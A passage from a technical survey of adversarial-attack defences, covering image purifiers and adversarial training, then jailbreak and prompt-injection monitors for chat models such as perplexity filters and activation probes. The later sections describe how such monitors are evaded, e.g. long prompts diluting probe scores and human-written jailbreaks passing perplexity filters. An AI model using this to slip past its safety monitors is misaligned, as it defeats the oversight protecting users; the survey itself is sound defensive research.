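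A trapdoor ties the trace more closely to fooling the network, because the easiest route to the wrong label now passes through the trapdoor. But the network's natural weaknesses remain, and an attacker who knows that trapdoors exist has a reason to look for a route that avoids them.

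## Correcting the features, the image or the network itself

Li and colleagues' logit corrector uses only the 1,000 class scores, so it cannot recognise an attacked image whose logits resemble those of a clean one. The features of inner layers and the image itself hold more information, and a defender can correct either of those instead, or retrain the network so that there is less to correct.

Corrections made closer to the input should be harder to evade, because the attacker has more to imitate. An attacker limited to small changes cannot make a picture of a dog look like a cat to a person. But most correctors are neural networks too, so an attacker who knows about the corrector can also attack it.

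### Reading the class from intermediate layers

In ordinary networks, attacks disturb early layers less than late ones, so intermediate layers may still contain good evidence of the original class. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, built a defence on this idea. It has three parts:

1. **Auxiliary classifiers.** A single-layer classifier reads each intermediate layer's output, and another layer combines its scores with the network's own logits. Both learn from clean, labelled images.
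2. **Autoencoders.** A small network rebuilds the image, using the auxiliary classifiers' scores as extra input. It learns from clean images to make the classifier respond to the rebuilt image as it did to the original.
3. **A selector.** Another small network estimates which of these corrections are likely to be right. It learns from images attacked with PGD. The defence then picks one or three corrections at random, favouring those that the selector rates highly, and averages their outputs.

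The paper claims that attacks affect intermediate layers less than the last layer. Its proof shows only that an intermediate classifier can still be right after an attack, so the claim depends on the experiments.

The table gives accuracy without the defence, and accuracy with it under uninformed and informed attacks. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a quarter of the usual limit on those datasets, and by up to 0.1 on MNIST.

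| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 4.0% | 77.6% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W (ℓ2) | 9.6% | 34.7% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.0% | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 6.0% | 54.9% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | C&W (ℓ2) | 4.1% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| MNIST | PGD | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 1.6% | 85.4% | 7.0% |
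| MNIST | C&W (ℓ2) | 2.7% | 61.4% | 75.4% |

Against uninformed attackers, the defence works well on DeepFool, which stops just past the classifier's own boundary and may not cross an auxiliary classifier's. It does far worse on PGD, even with such small changes. (A second table in the paper gives 25.6% for what appears to be the same PGD test on CIFAR-10, still a low figure.)

Informed PGD removes almost all of the benefit on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Yang, Lin and colleagues also tested the auxiliary classifiers alone. Under informed attack, these classifiers corrected the output effectively only on MNIST.

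The MNIST result for C&W shows that some of the informed attacks were too weak. An informed attacker can always ignore the defence and run the uninformed attack, so accuracy under the best informed attack cannot exceed the 61.4% measured under the uninformed one, yet the table gives 75.4%. One reason may be that the random choice of corrections makes gradients noisy, which can cause an attack to fail even if the network has not become robust.

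### Pulling features back to their clean values

Khan and Krawczyk (2025) corrected features directly in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. Their task was to find defects in photographs of factory products when only a few pictures of good products are available. DINOv2, a large pretrained image network that they left unchanged, turns each small patch of a photograph into a vector of 384 features. The system compares each vector with stored vectors from the good products, and a large distance to the nearest one suggests a defect. An attacker can make the system mistake good products for defective ones, or the reverse.

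Their *FeaturePurifier* is a small network that adds a correction to each feature vector p:

h(p) = p + V_2 max(0, V_1 p + c_1) + c_2.

V_2 and c_2 start at zero, so before training h(p) = p and the purifier changes nothing. It then learns from pairs of a clean vector p_n and the vector p̃_n for the same patch after an attack or added noise. With M pairs, the loss is

(1/M) Σ_n ‖h(p̃_n) − p_n‖² + (1/M) Σ_n ‖h(p_n) − p_n‖².

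The first part of the loss falls as the purifier moves altered features closer to their clean values. The second part penalizes any change to clean features. Li and colleagues mixed clean samples into their corrector's training data for the same purpose, but they trained it to output labels rather than features.

The two parts conflict when an attack gives one patch the features of another. If p̃ for a scratched surface equals the clean vector p′ of a smooth one, the first part trains the purifier to return the scratched surface's clean vector, while the second trains it to return p′. With one example of each, the total squared error is smallest at the midpoint of the two vectors, which is wrong for both. A correction that uses only features therefore has the same weakness as one that uses only logits, although it is harder for an attack to match another patch's features than its logits.

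The purifier needs very little data. For each picture of a good product, Khan and Krawczyk made four noisy versions and one attacked version. They also shifted the photograph several times by a few pixels and took the median result, because an attack on this kind of network depends on where the patch boundaries fall.

The table gives the AUROC for separating defective from good products, using four pictures of good products per category and an attack limit of 8/255. The three datasets contain different kinds of product.

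| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Clean, defended | Uninformed, defended | Informed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 97.7% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 89.5% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 76.3% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

Most of the recovery comes from the purifier. Used alone, it reached 78.4% on MVTec-AD and 62.5% on VisA under the uninformed attack, slightly more than the full defence. Shifting alone reached 53.7% and 46.5%, but adding it to the purifier helped locate defects within an image.

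Under informed attack, the defended system does modestly better than guessing on MVTec-AD and only slightly better on MPDD. On VisA, the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one, so a stronger informed attack probably exists. Correction is easier here than in classification in one respect, because the purifier does not have to recover one of 1,000 labels.

### Cleaning the image before the network sees it

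A *denoiser* is a network trained to remove the attacker's change from an image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that training one to minimise the pixel difference between the cleaned image x̂ and the original x works badly. They tested two designs in front of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. For an attack limit of 16/255, the table shows the remaining average difference per value from the original image and the network's accuracy.

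| Denoiser | Remaining difference | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 76.7% | 14.4% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| Network that predicts the noise and subtracts it | 0.0164 | 75.3% | 13.8% |

The second design removed more than 60% of the pixel difference, but accuracy fell slightly. The rest of the attack still grew from layer to layer, which Liao and colleagues call *error amplification*. The autoencoder left the image further from the original but more than doubled accuracy on attacked images. It probably discarded fine detail, including some of the attack, which would explain both this gain and its poor accuracy on clean images.

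They therefore changed the loss to

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖,

where f_l is the classifier's output at a late layer l and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The denoiser still edits pixels, but it now learns to remove the changes that matter to the classifier. One version compares logits, and another compares the last convolutional layer, whose averages are the penultimate features.

The denoiser's training target is the classifier's response to the clean image, so this method needs no labels. If the classifier gets the clean image wrong, the target is still that wrong response, so the denoiser gains nothing from label leaking. Label leaking is the likely cause of the logit corrector's 88.29% result.

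Liao and colleagues built the training set from 30,000 ImageNet images, with seven attacked versions of each, made against three networks. They report that the denoiser also works on classes it wasn't trained on and when placed in front of other classifiers. It won a public competition for defences.

These results do not cover attackers who know about the denoiser. The paper's "white-box" attacks target only the classifier, and it acknowledges in a footnote that others would call them oblivious. An attacker who also has the denoiser can treat the two networks as one and follow the combined gradient, as with the blurring defence in the previous section.

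### Adding noise and removing it again

A denoiser trained on attacked images may fail on unfamiliar attacks. *Diffusion purification* avoids this by burying the attack under random noise. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained on clean images to remove noise in small steps. The method has three stages:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, whether or not someone has attacked it.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step.
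3. Give the result to the unchanged classifier.

Noise can hide an attack without hiding the picture because the attack moves the image only a short distance. Suppose an attack moves an image by an ℓ2 distance d, and the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 2d to every pixel value. Someone who had both the original and the attacked image could guess which one a noisy copy came from about 60% of the time. Roth and colleagues found that the nearest other image in the dataset was about 13 times as far from the original as the attacked image was, and a guess between two images that far apart would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

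Purification is much harder than choosing between two known pictures, because the purifier has to account for every image that could have produced the noisy copy. The defender has to add enough noise to remove the whole attack, but not so much that the diffusion model could produce a convincing picture of another class.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses far more noise than earlier purifiers, and keeps the result close to the input by pulling the image back towards it during denoising. Each step mixes the diffusion model's update with a move towards a target image a short random distance from the input. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before denoising ends.

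Where the pull stops strongly affects accuracy. When it continued to the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attack along with the picture. Stopping it earlier improved accuracy on attacked images up to a point, but lowered accuracy on clean ones. Adding more initial noise also improved accuracy under attack at first, then reduced it, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

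NADD purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor. The most accurate earlier method in the comparison takes 47 seconds.

### Searching for a more ordinary image nearby

Other purifiers make small changes to the image until it looks more like a typical clean one. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that hides some patches of an image and rebuilds them from the rest. Attacks make the rebuilt patches much worse, even when the attacked image looks normal to a person. The purifier therefore adjusts the pixels by gradient steps, as a PGD attack does, but to reduce the rebuilding error.

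*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) also searches for an image with a low reconstruction error, but measures the error after adding noise. The search can move the image by at most a fixed ℓ2 distance, the *purification radius*. This radius makes it easy to see the trade-off between removing the attack and changing the image, shown here on CIFAR-10 with an attack limit of 8/255.

| Purification radius | Clean | Uninformed attack | Informed attack |
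|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, so all three radii are large enough to undo it. Increasing the radius from 2 to 3 helps only against the informed attack, where it raises accuracy by 20.9 points. It lowers accuracy by 5.5 points on clean images and by 3.7 under the uninformed attack. A defender who tuned the radius against uninformed attacks would therefore choose the setting that does worst against informed ones.

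### The same purifier under stronger attacks

Corrections made when the system is in use are hard to test because an informed attacker needs gradients through the whole process. A diffusion purifier may run for hundreds of steps, with fresh random noise each time. Attackers average gradients over many runs to handle the noise, a method called *expectation over transformation*. They may also use a rough approximation of the purifier's gradient when the exact one takes too much memory or computation.

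The choice of attack can greatly change the result. All three 2026 papers include DiffPure, a diffusion purifier from 2022, in their comparisons. The table lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10, always with an attack limit of 8/255.

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Averaged over runs, with roughly approximated gradients | 81.5% |
| AutoAttack | 63.1% |
| PGD averaged over runs | 46.8% |
| PGD averaged over runs, with exact gradients (larger classifier) | 42.2% |

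The first three figures come from Nguyen and colleagues and the last from Dou and colleagues. The latter explain that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers because it cannot find useful gradients. NADD shows the same pattern, with 85.2%, 71.1% and 59.5% under the first three kinds of attack.

An attacker who also knows the random numbers a purifier uses can do even more damage. Hoang and colleagues cite tests in which such attacks cut accuracy to 16.8% with one diffusion purifier and 5.0% with another. Extra training raised the 5.0% to 39.2% but barely changed the 16.8%. Much of the purifiers' apparent robustness had therefore come from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

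Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker may be unrealistic. A defender can draw new random numbers for every image and keep them secret, which is easier than keeping the method secret. But randomness gives weak protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. If an attacked image fooled the purifier on 30% of random draws, submitting it five times would have an 83% chance of fooling the purifier at least once.

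Their own purifier fixes its random numbers in advance, and the test already covers an attacker who knows them. However, the attack behind the 69.1% figure used a rough gradient, computed as if the purifier left the image unchanged. Similar approximations made DiffPure look 35 points more robust, and NADD 26 points more robust, than they looked under PGD averaged over runs. A better attack could lower the 69.1% considerably.

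The same problem affects the comparison with rival methods. Hoang and colleagues list accuracies of 42.2% and 47.7% for two diffusion purifiers under what they describe as an approximate attack, and 67.9% for their own method. Dou and colleagues list the same two figures as results with exact gradients. If Dou and colleagues are right, the two purifiers were tested against a stronger attack than Hoang's method was.

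### Training the network to resist

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. It chooses the weights of the network f to minimise the average, over training images x with labels y, of

max_δ L(f(x + δ), y),

where L is the loss and δ can be any change within the limit. In practice, PGD or a similar attack searches for a harmful δ. The network gradually learns features that small changes disturb less, which also removes much of the trace in the last layers.

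A widely used version, TRADES, has a loss in two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β max_δ KL(f(x + δ), f(x)).

The first part rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second penalises any change in the network's output under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger β makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. The FeaturePurifier also balances robustness against accuracy on clean images, but it leaves the feature extractor as vulnerable as before.

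The table compares adversarial training with purification on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier throughout. The labels 2021 and 2023 are the years of the training methods.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2021) | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training (2023) | 91.1% | not given | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
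| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| AMRM-Pure, best version | 93.1% | 62.1% | 75.8% |

The ranking depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the two new purifiers beat adversarial training by 8 to 12 points. Under PGD, which averages over the purifiers' randomness, adversarial training does better. A defence should be judged by its result under the most successful attack, so the fair comparison is 63.4% for adversarial training against at most 62.1% for purification. Dou and colleagues tested 512 images, so that difference is within the margin of error of about four points.

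On clean images, the best version of AMRM-Pure was more accurate than both adversarially trained networks, while DiffPure and NADD were about a point less accurate than the 2023 network. AMRM-Pure also needed no extra images, whereas the 2023 network trained on a million. But other researchers have had more time to look for weaknesses in adversarial training. AutoAttack also lowers its accuracy slightly more than plain PGD does, as expected. The highest robust accuracy for adversarial training in these comparisons was 66.6% under AutoAttack, from a larger network trained with extra data that reached 92.2% on clean images.

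On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, and 76.2% on clean images. The best adversarially trained network in their table scored 39.1% under attack and 63.9% on clean images. They call their result a record for both kinds of defence, but the networks they compared with are several years old. They also give only AutoAttack results for ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 NADD looked almost 12 points more robust under AutoAttack than under PGD. Their two-point lead over the next-best purifier is within the margin of error for 512 images.

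Adding a later correction to an adversarially trained network helps little against strong attacks. Yang, Lin and colleagues added a simplified version of their defence to a TRADES network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under informed AutoAttack fell from 47.2% to 47.1%, and clean accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%. Accuracy under DeepFool rose from 0.6% to 33.7%, but an attack that changed the images slightly more than DeepFool does might have removed that gain.

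### Choosing where to correct

The table sets one example of each approach side by side. The logit corrector's figures are for ImageNet and the others for CIFAR-10.

| Place of correction | Information available | Attacked training examples | Clean accuracy | Informed PGD or AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (PGD corrector) | Class scores | Needed | 73.9%, down from 76.1% | Not tested |
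| Features (FACM) | Inner layers, plus a rebuilt image | Needed for the selector | 91.9%, down from 94.4% | 0.6% at 2/255 |
| Image (NADD) | Whole image | Not needed | 90.2% | 59.5% at 8/255 |
| Network (adversarial training, 2023) | Whole image | Needed throughout training | 91.1% | 63.4% at 8/255 |

Giving a correction more information does not necessarily make it robust. FACM uses inner layers and rebuilds the image, yet informed PGD defeats it with changes a quarter of the size of those NADD was tested against. The denoiser of Liao and colleagues also uses the whole image, but an informed attacker can compute gradients through the denoiser and classifier together. The approaches that keep substantial accuracy either restore the image with a model of what clean images look like or make the classifier less sensitive.

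Purification suits a defender who cannot retrain the classifier and can accept about a second of computation per image. Adversarial training does not slow the classifier at inference, but the developer has to choose a type and size of attack in advance, and the network may be less robust to other attacks.

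## Adversarial inputs to language models

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly but can only replace a word with another, so gradient attacks such as PGD do not apply directly to text. Many attacks on text classifiers instead try replacement words until the label changes. Like image classifiers, text classifiers have a fixed list of labels, a logit for each, and an original label to recover. Chat models have none of these, so the three premises are harder to apply to them.

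### Removing one word at a time

In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022), Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues built a detector for attacks that replace a few words while keeping the text grammatical and close in meaning. The label changes only because of those few words, so removing one of them should often restore the original label.

The defender replaces each word x_i in turn with a marker for an unknown word and runs the classifier again. If y* is the label of the complete text, the word's score is

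WDR(x_i) = f(x∖x_i)_{y*} − max_{y≠y*} f(x∖x_i)_y,

where f(x∖x_i)_y is the logit of class y without that word. The score is the log-odds of the predicted class against its strongest rival. A negative score means that removing this one word changes the label.

In one example, a review calls a film the "worst" trash and a "sick" joke, and the classifier labels the review negative. The attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the label becomes positive. The table shows the predicted label's lead after each removal.

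| Word removed | Clean review | Attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing "worst" from the clean review halves the lead but does not change the label, while removing either replacement word from the attacked review does change it. Roth and colleagues' noise test is similar but uses random noise instead of removing words.

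Mosca and colleagues sorted each text's scores and trained an XGBoost classifier on them, using 1,500 clean and 1,500 attacked film reviews. The classifier detected 95.2% of attacks on DistilBERT, a compact language model, with a false positive rate of 10.5%. Lowering the threshold raised the detection rate to 98.4% and the false positive rate to 17.7%. If one review in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than one in 100 flagged reviews would be actual attacks at either threshold.

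It is unclear how much the learning contributes. The three most extreme scores influenced the detector most, so a hand-written rule that flags any text with a negative score might do nearly as well, but Mosca and colleagues do not report testing one. They compared their detector with an existing method that is based on word frequency and has a single threshold to set. The learned detector had the higher F1 score in 22 of 28 settings. It did especially well on BAE, an attack that uses a language model to choose words that fit the context. It caught 96.3% of attacked film reviews, while the frequency method caught 50.2%.

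Those F1 scores come from test sets in which half the texts were attacks. On the attack used for training, the learned detector caught about 94% of attacks and the frequency method about 83%. But the reported figures imply that the frequency method wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of clean reviews, compared with about 10% for the learned detector. So when attacks are rare, a larger share of the frequency method's alarms would be real than of the learned detector's.

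The learned detector transferred well without retraining, reaching an F1 of 92.4% on a larger network, 93.1% on news articles and 94.2% on a different attack. It did much worse on a set of short film reviews, at 74.1%, because a single word often decides the label of a short text even when the text is clean. It also has to run the classifier once per word. Mosca and colleagues left attackers who know about the detector to future work.

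### What changes with a chat model

A chat model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the final layer produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to draw out an answer that the developer trained the model not to give. Whether it succeeds depends on the whole answer, and no logit stands for "harmful answer", so a defender has no single list of class scores to inspect or correct.

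The limit on the size of the change also loses its purpose. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people do not check prompts by eye, so an attacker gains little by making the attack invisible. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, since automated attacks on language models take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers.

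Some monitors, such as perplexity filters, check prompts for signs of tampering. Others, such as the activation classifiers described below, check for harmful content, whether the user asked for it plainly or through a jailbreak.

### Flagging improbable text

Some jailbreaks come from a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. The result is usually gibberish, which suggests a simple rule: flag text that a language model finds very improbable. The standard measure is *perplexity*. For a prompt of t tokens it is

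exp(−(1/t) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter lets all of those requests through and relies on the chat model's own training to handle them. The filter stopped at least 99% of the machine-made jailbreaks on five open models. A version that checks the prompt ten tokens at a time stopped all of them.

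On average, the basic filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the ten-token version flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues consider this too many false alarms to justify refusing flagged prompts outright, and suggest passing them to other defences.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) measured about 175,000 harmless prompts and found high perplexity in very short ones and in those with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A perplexity threshold can mistake such prompts for attacks. Machine-made attacks are usually longer, because they add a string to a complete request, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It scored 94.2% on F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to catching attacks, compared with 87.2% for the better of two fixed perplexity thresholds.

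This result may not support the second premise, that hand-written rules make poor use of the traces, because the classifier also used the prompt's length. A person could write a rule that flags only prompts that are both long and improbable, and Alon and Kamfonas did not compare their classifier with such a rule.

Both methods miss attacks that read like ordinary text. The classifier caught 355 machine-made attacks and missed at most four, but it caught none of the 23 that people wrote. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well on an attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly on one whose text is readable. Improbable text is thus a trace of only one way of searching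 for attacks, much as extreme logits are a trace of PGD but not of DeepFool.

### Classifiers on internal activations

Developers can also train a small classifier, or *probe*, on the chat model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

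Their probe has the same form as the last layer of an image classifier. At each token t it computes

z_t = ⟨W, ψ_t⟩ + b,

where ψ_t joins the activations of all the model's layers at that token, and W and b come from training. The probe did worse whenever it used fewer layers, which suggests that the last layers alone do not hold all the useful evidence.

Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score each token. A harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that opening as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average z_t over 16 tokens to get z̄_t, then weight the loss at each token in proportion to exp(z̄_t). If three positions have averages of −4, −4 and 3, the last receives 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the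 loss. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

In the complete system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful content. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the language model's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

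Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges for further checks, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. At most 0.05% of exchanges were therefore false alarms, a far lower rate than for the text detectors above.

The table compares this system with three others that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

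| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The table shows computation relative to its oldest system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system uses about 1% as much computation as the chat model itself, compared with 23.7% for the company's first version.

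The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker, because testers found only one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average and, if attempts are independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different chat models, and the test questions changed between some of the trials.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 90-token request hidden in 900,000 tokens of code makes up only one ten-thousandth of the average.

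Their preferred probe instead takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Type of prompt | Simple probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
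| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer, because each added token is another chance for one. A probe that took the maximum over single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The noise test's thresholds had the same weakness with 1,000 classes.

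The preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also tried relying on the probe when its score was extreme and sending the remaining 8% or so of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

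The Google and Anthropic figures cover different harms and types of prompt, so they are not comparable. Both also come from the developers. Attackers can evade activation monitors too, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### What correction means for generated text

An attacked image has one original label to restore, and so does an attacked text given to a classifier. Mosca and colleagues mention DISP, a learned method that tries to undo the attack on the text directly. One part of DISP finds suspicious words, and another estimates from the context which words they replaced.

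A jailbreak written from scratch is not an altered version of a harmless prompt, so there is no original to restore. If a program made the jailbreak by adding a string to a plain harmful request, recovering that request is useful only because the chat model would probably refuse it.

The simplest response to a detected attack is to refuse, which is usually the right output for a harmful request. Detecting the attack is therefore usually enough to determine the correct output, unlike with the altered stop sign, where the car still needed the sign's correct label. However, when the monitor wrongly flags a harmless request, the user gets no answer.

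Another response is to answer a safe reading of the request. For prompt injection, the safe reading is clear, since the model should do what the user asked and ignore the instructions in the email. For jailbreaks, Jain and colleagues had a second language model paraphrase each prompt before the chat model received it. The paraphrase should keep the meaning of an ordinary request but lose the exact string of tokens that an automated attack depends on. This resembles cleaning an image before classifying it and has a similar drawback. Paraphrasing can make the answers to ordinary prompts worse, so Jain and colleagues recommend it mainly for prompts that a detector has already flagged.

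A developer can also change the activations, which is the closest equivalent to Li and colleagues' logit corrector. The probes at Anthropic and Google only read activations. Cunningham and colleagues mention, but do not test, two methods that retrain the chat model with a loss computed from its activations. *Short-circuiting* trains the model so that harmful requests no longer produce the activations that lead to harmful answers. *Latent adversarial training* disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

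Choosing a training target is harder here than for a logit corrector. Li and colleagues could train theirs with the correct class for every attacked image. A harmful request has many acceptable answers, from a short refusal to general safety advice, and no single set of activations corresponds to all of them. The developer can train the model to avoid the harmful answer, but still has to decide what it should write instead.
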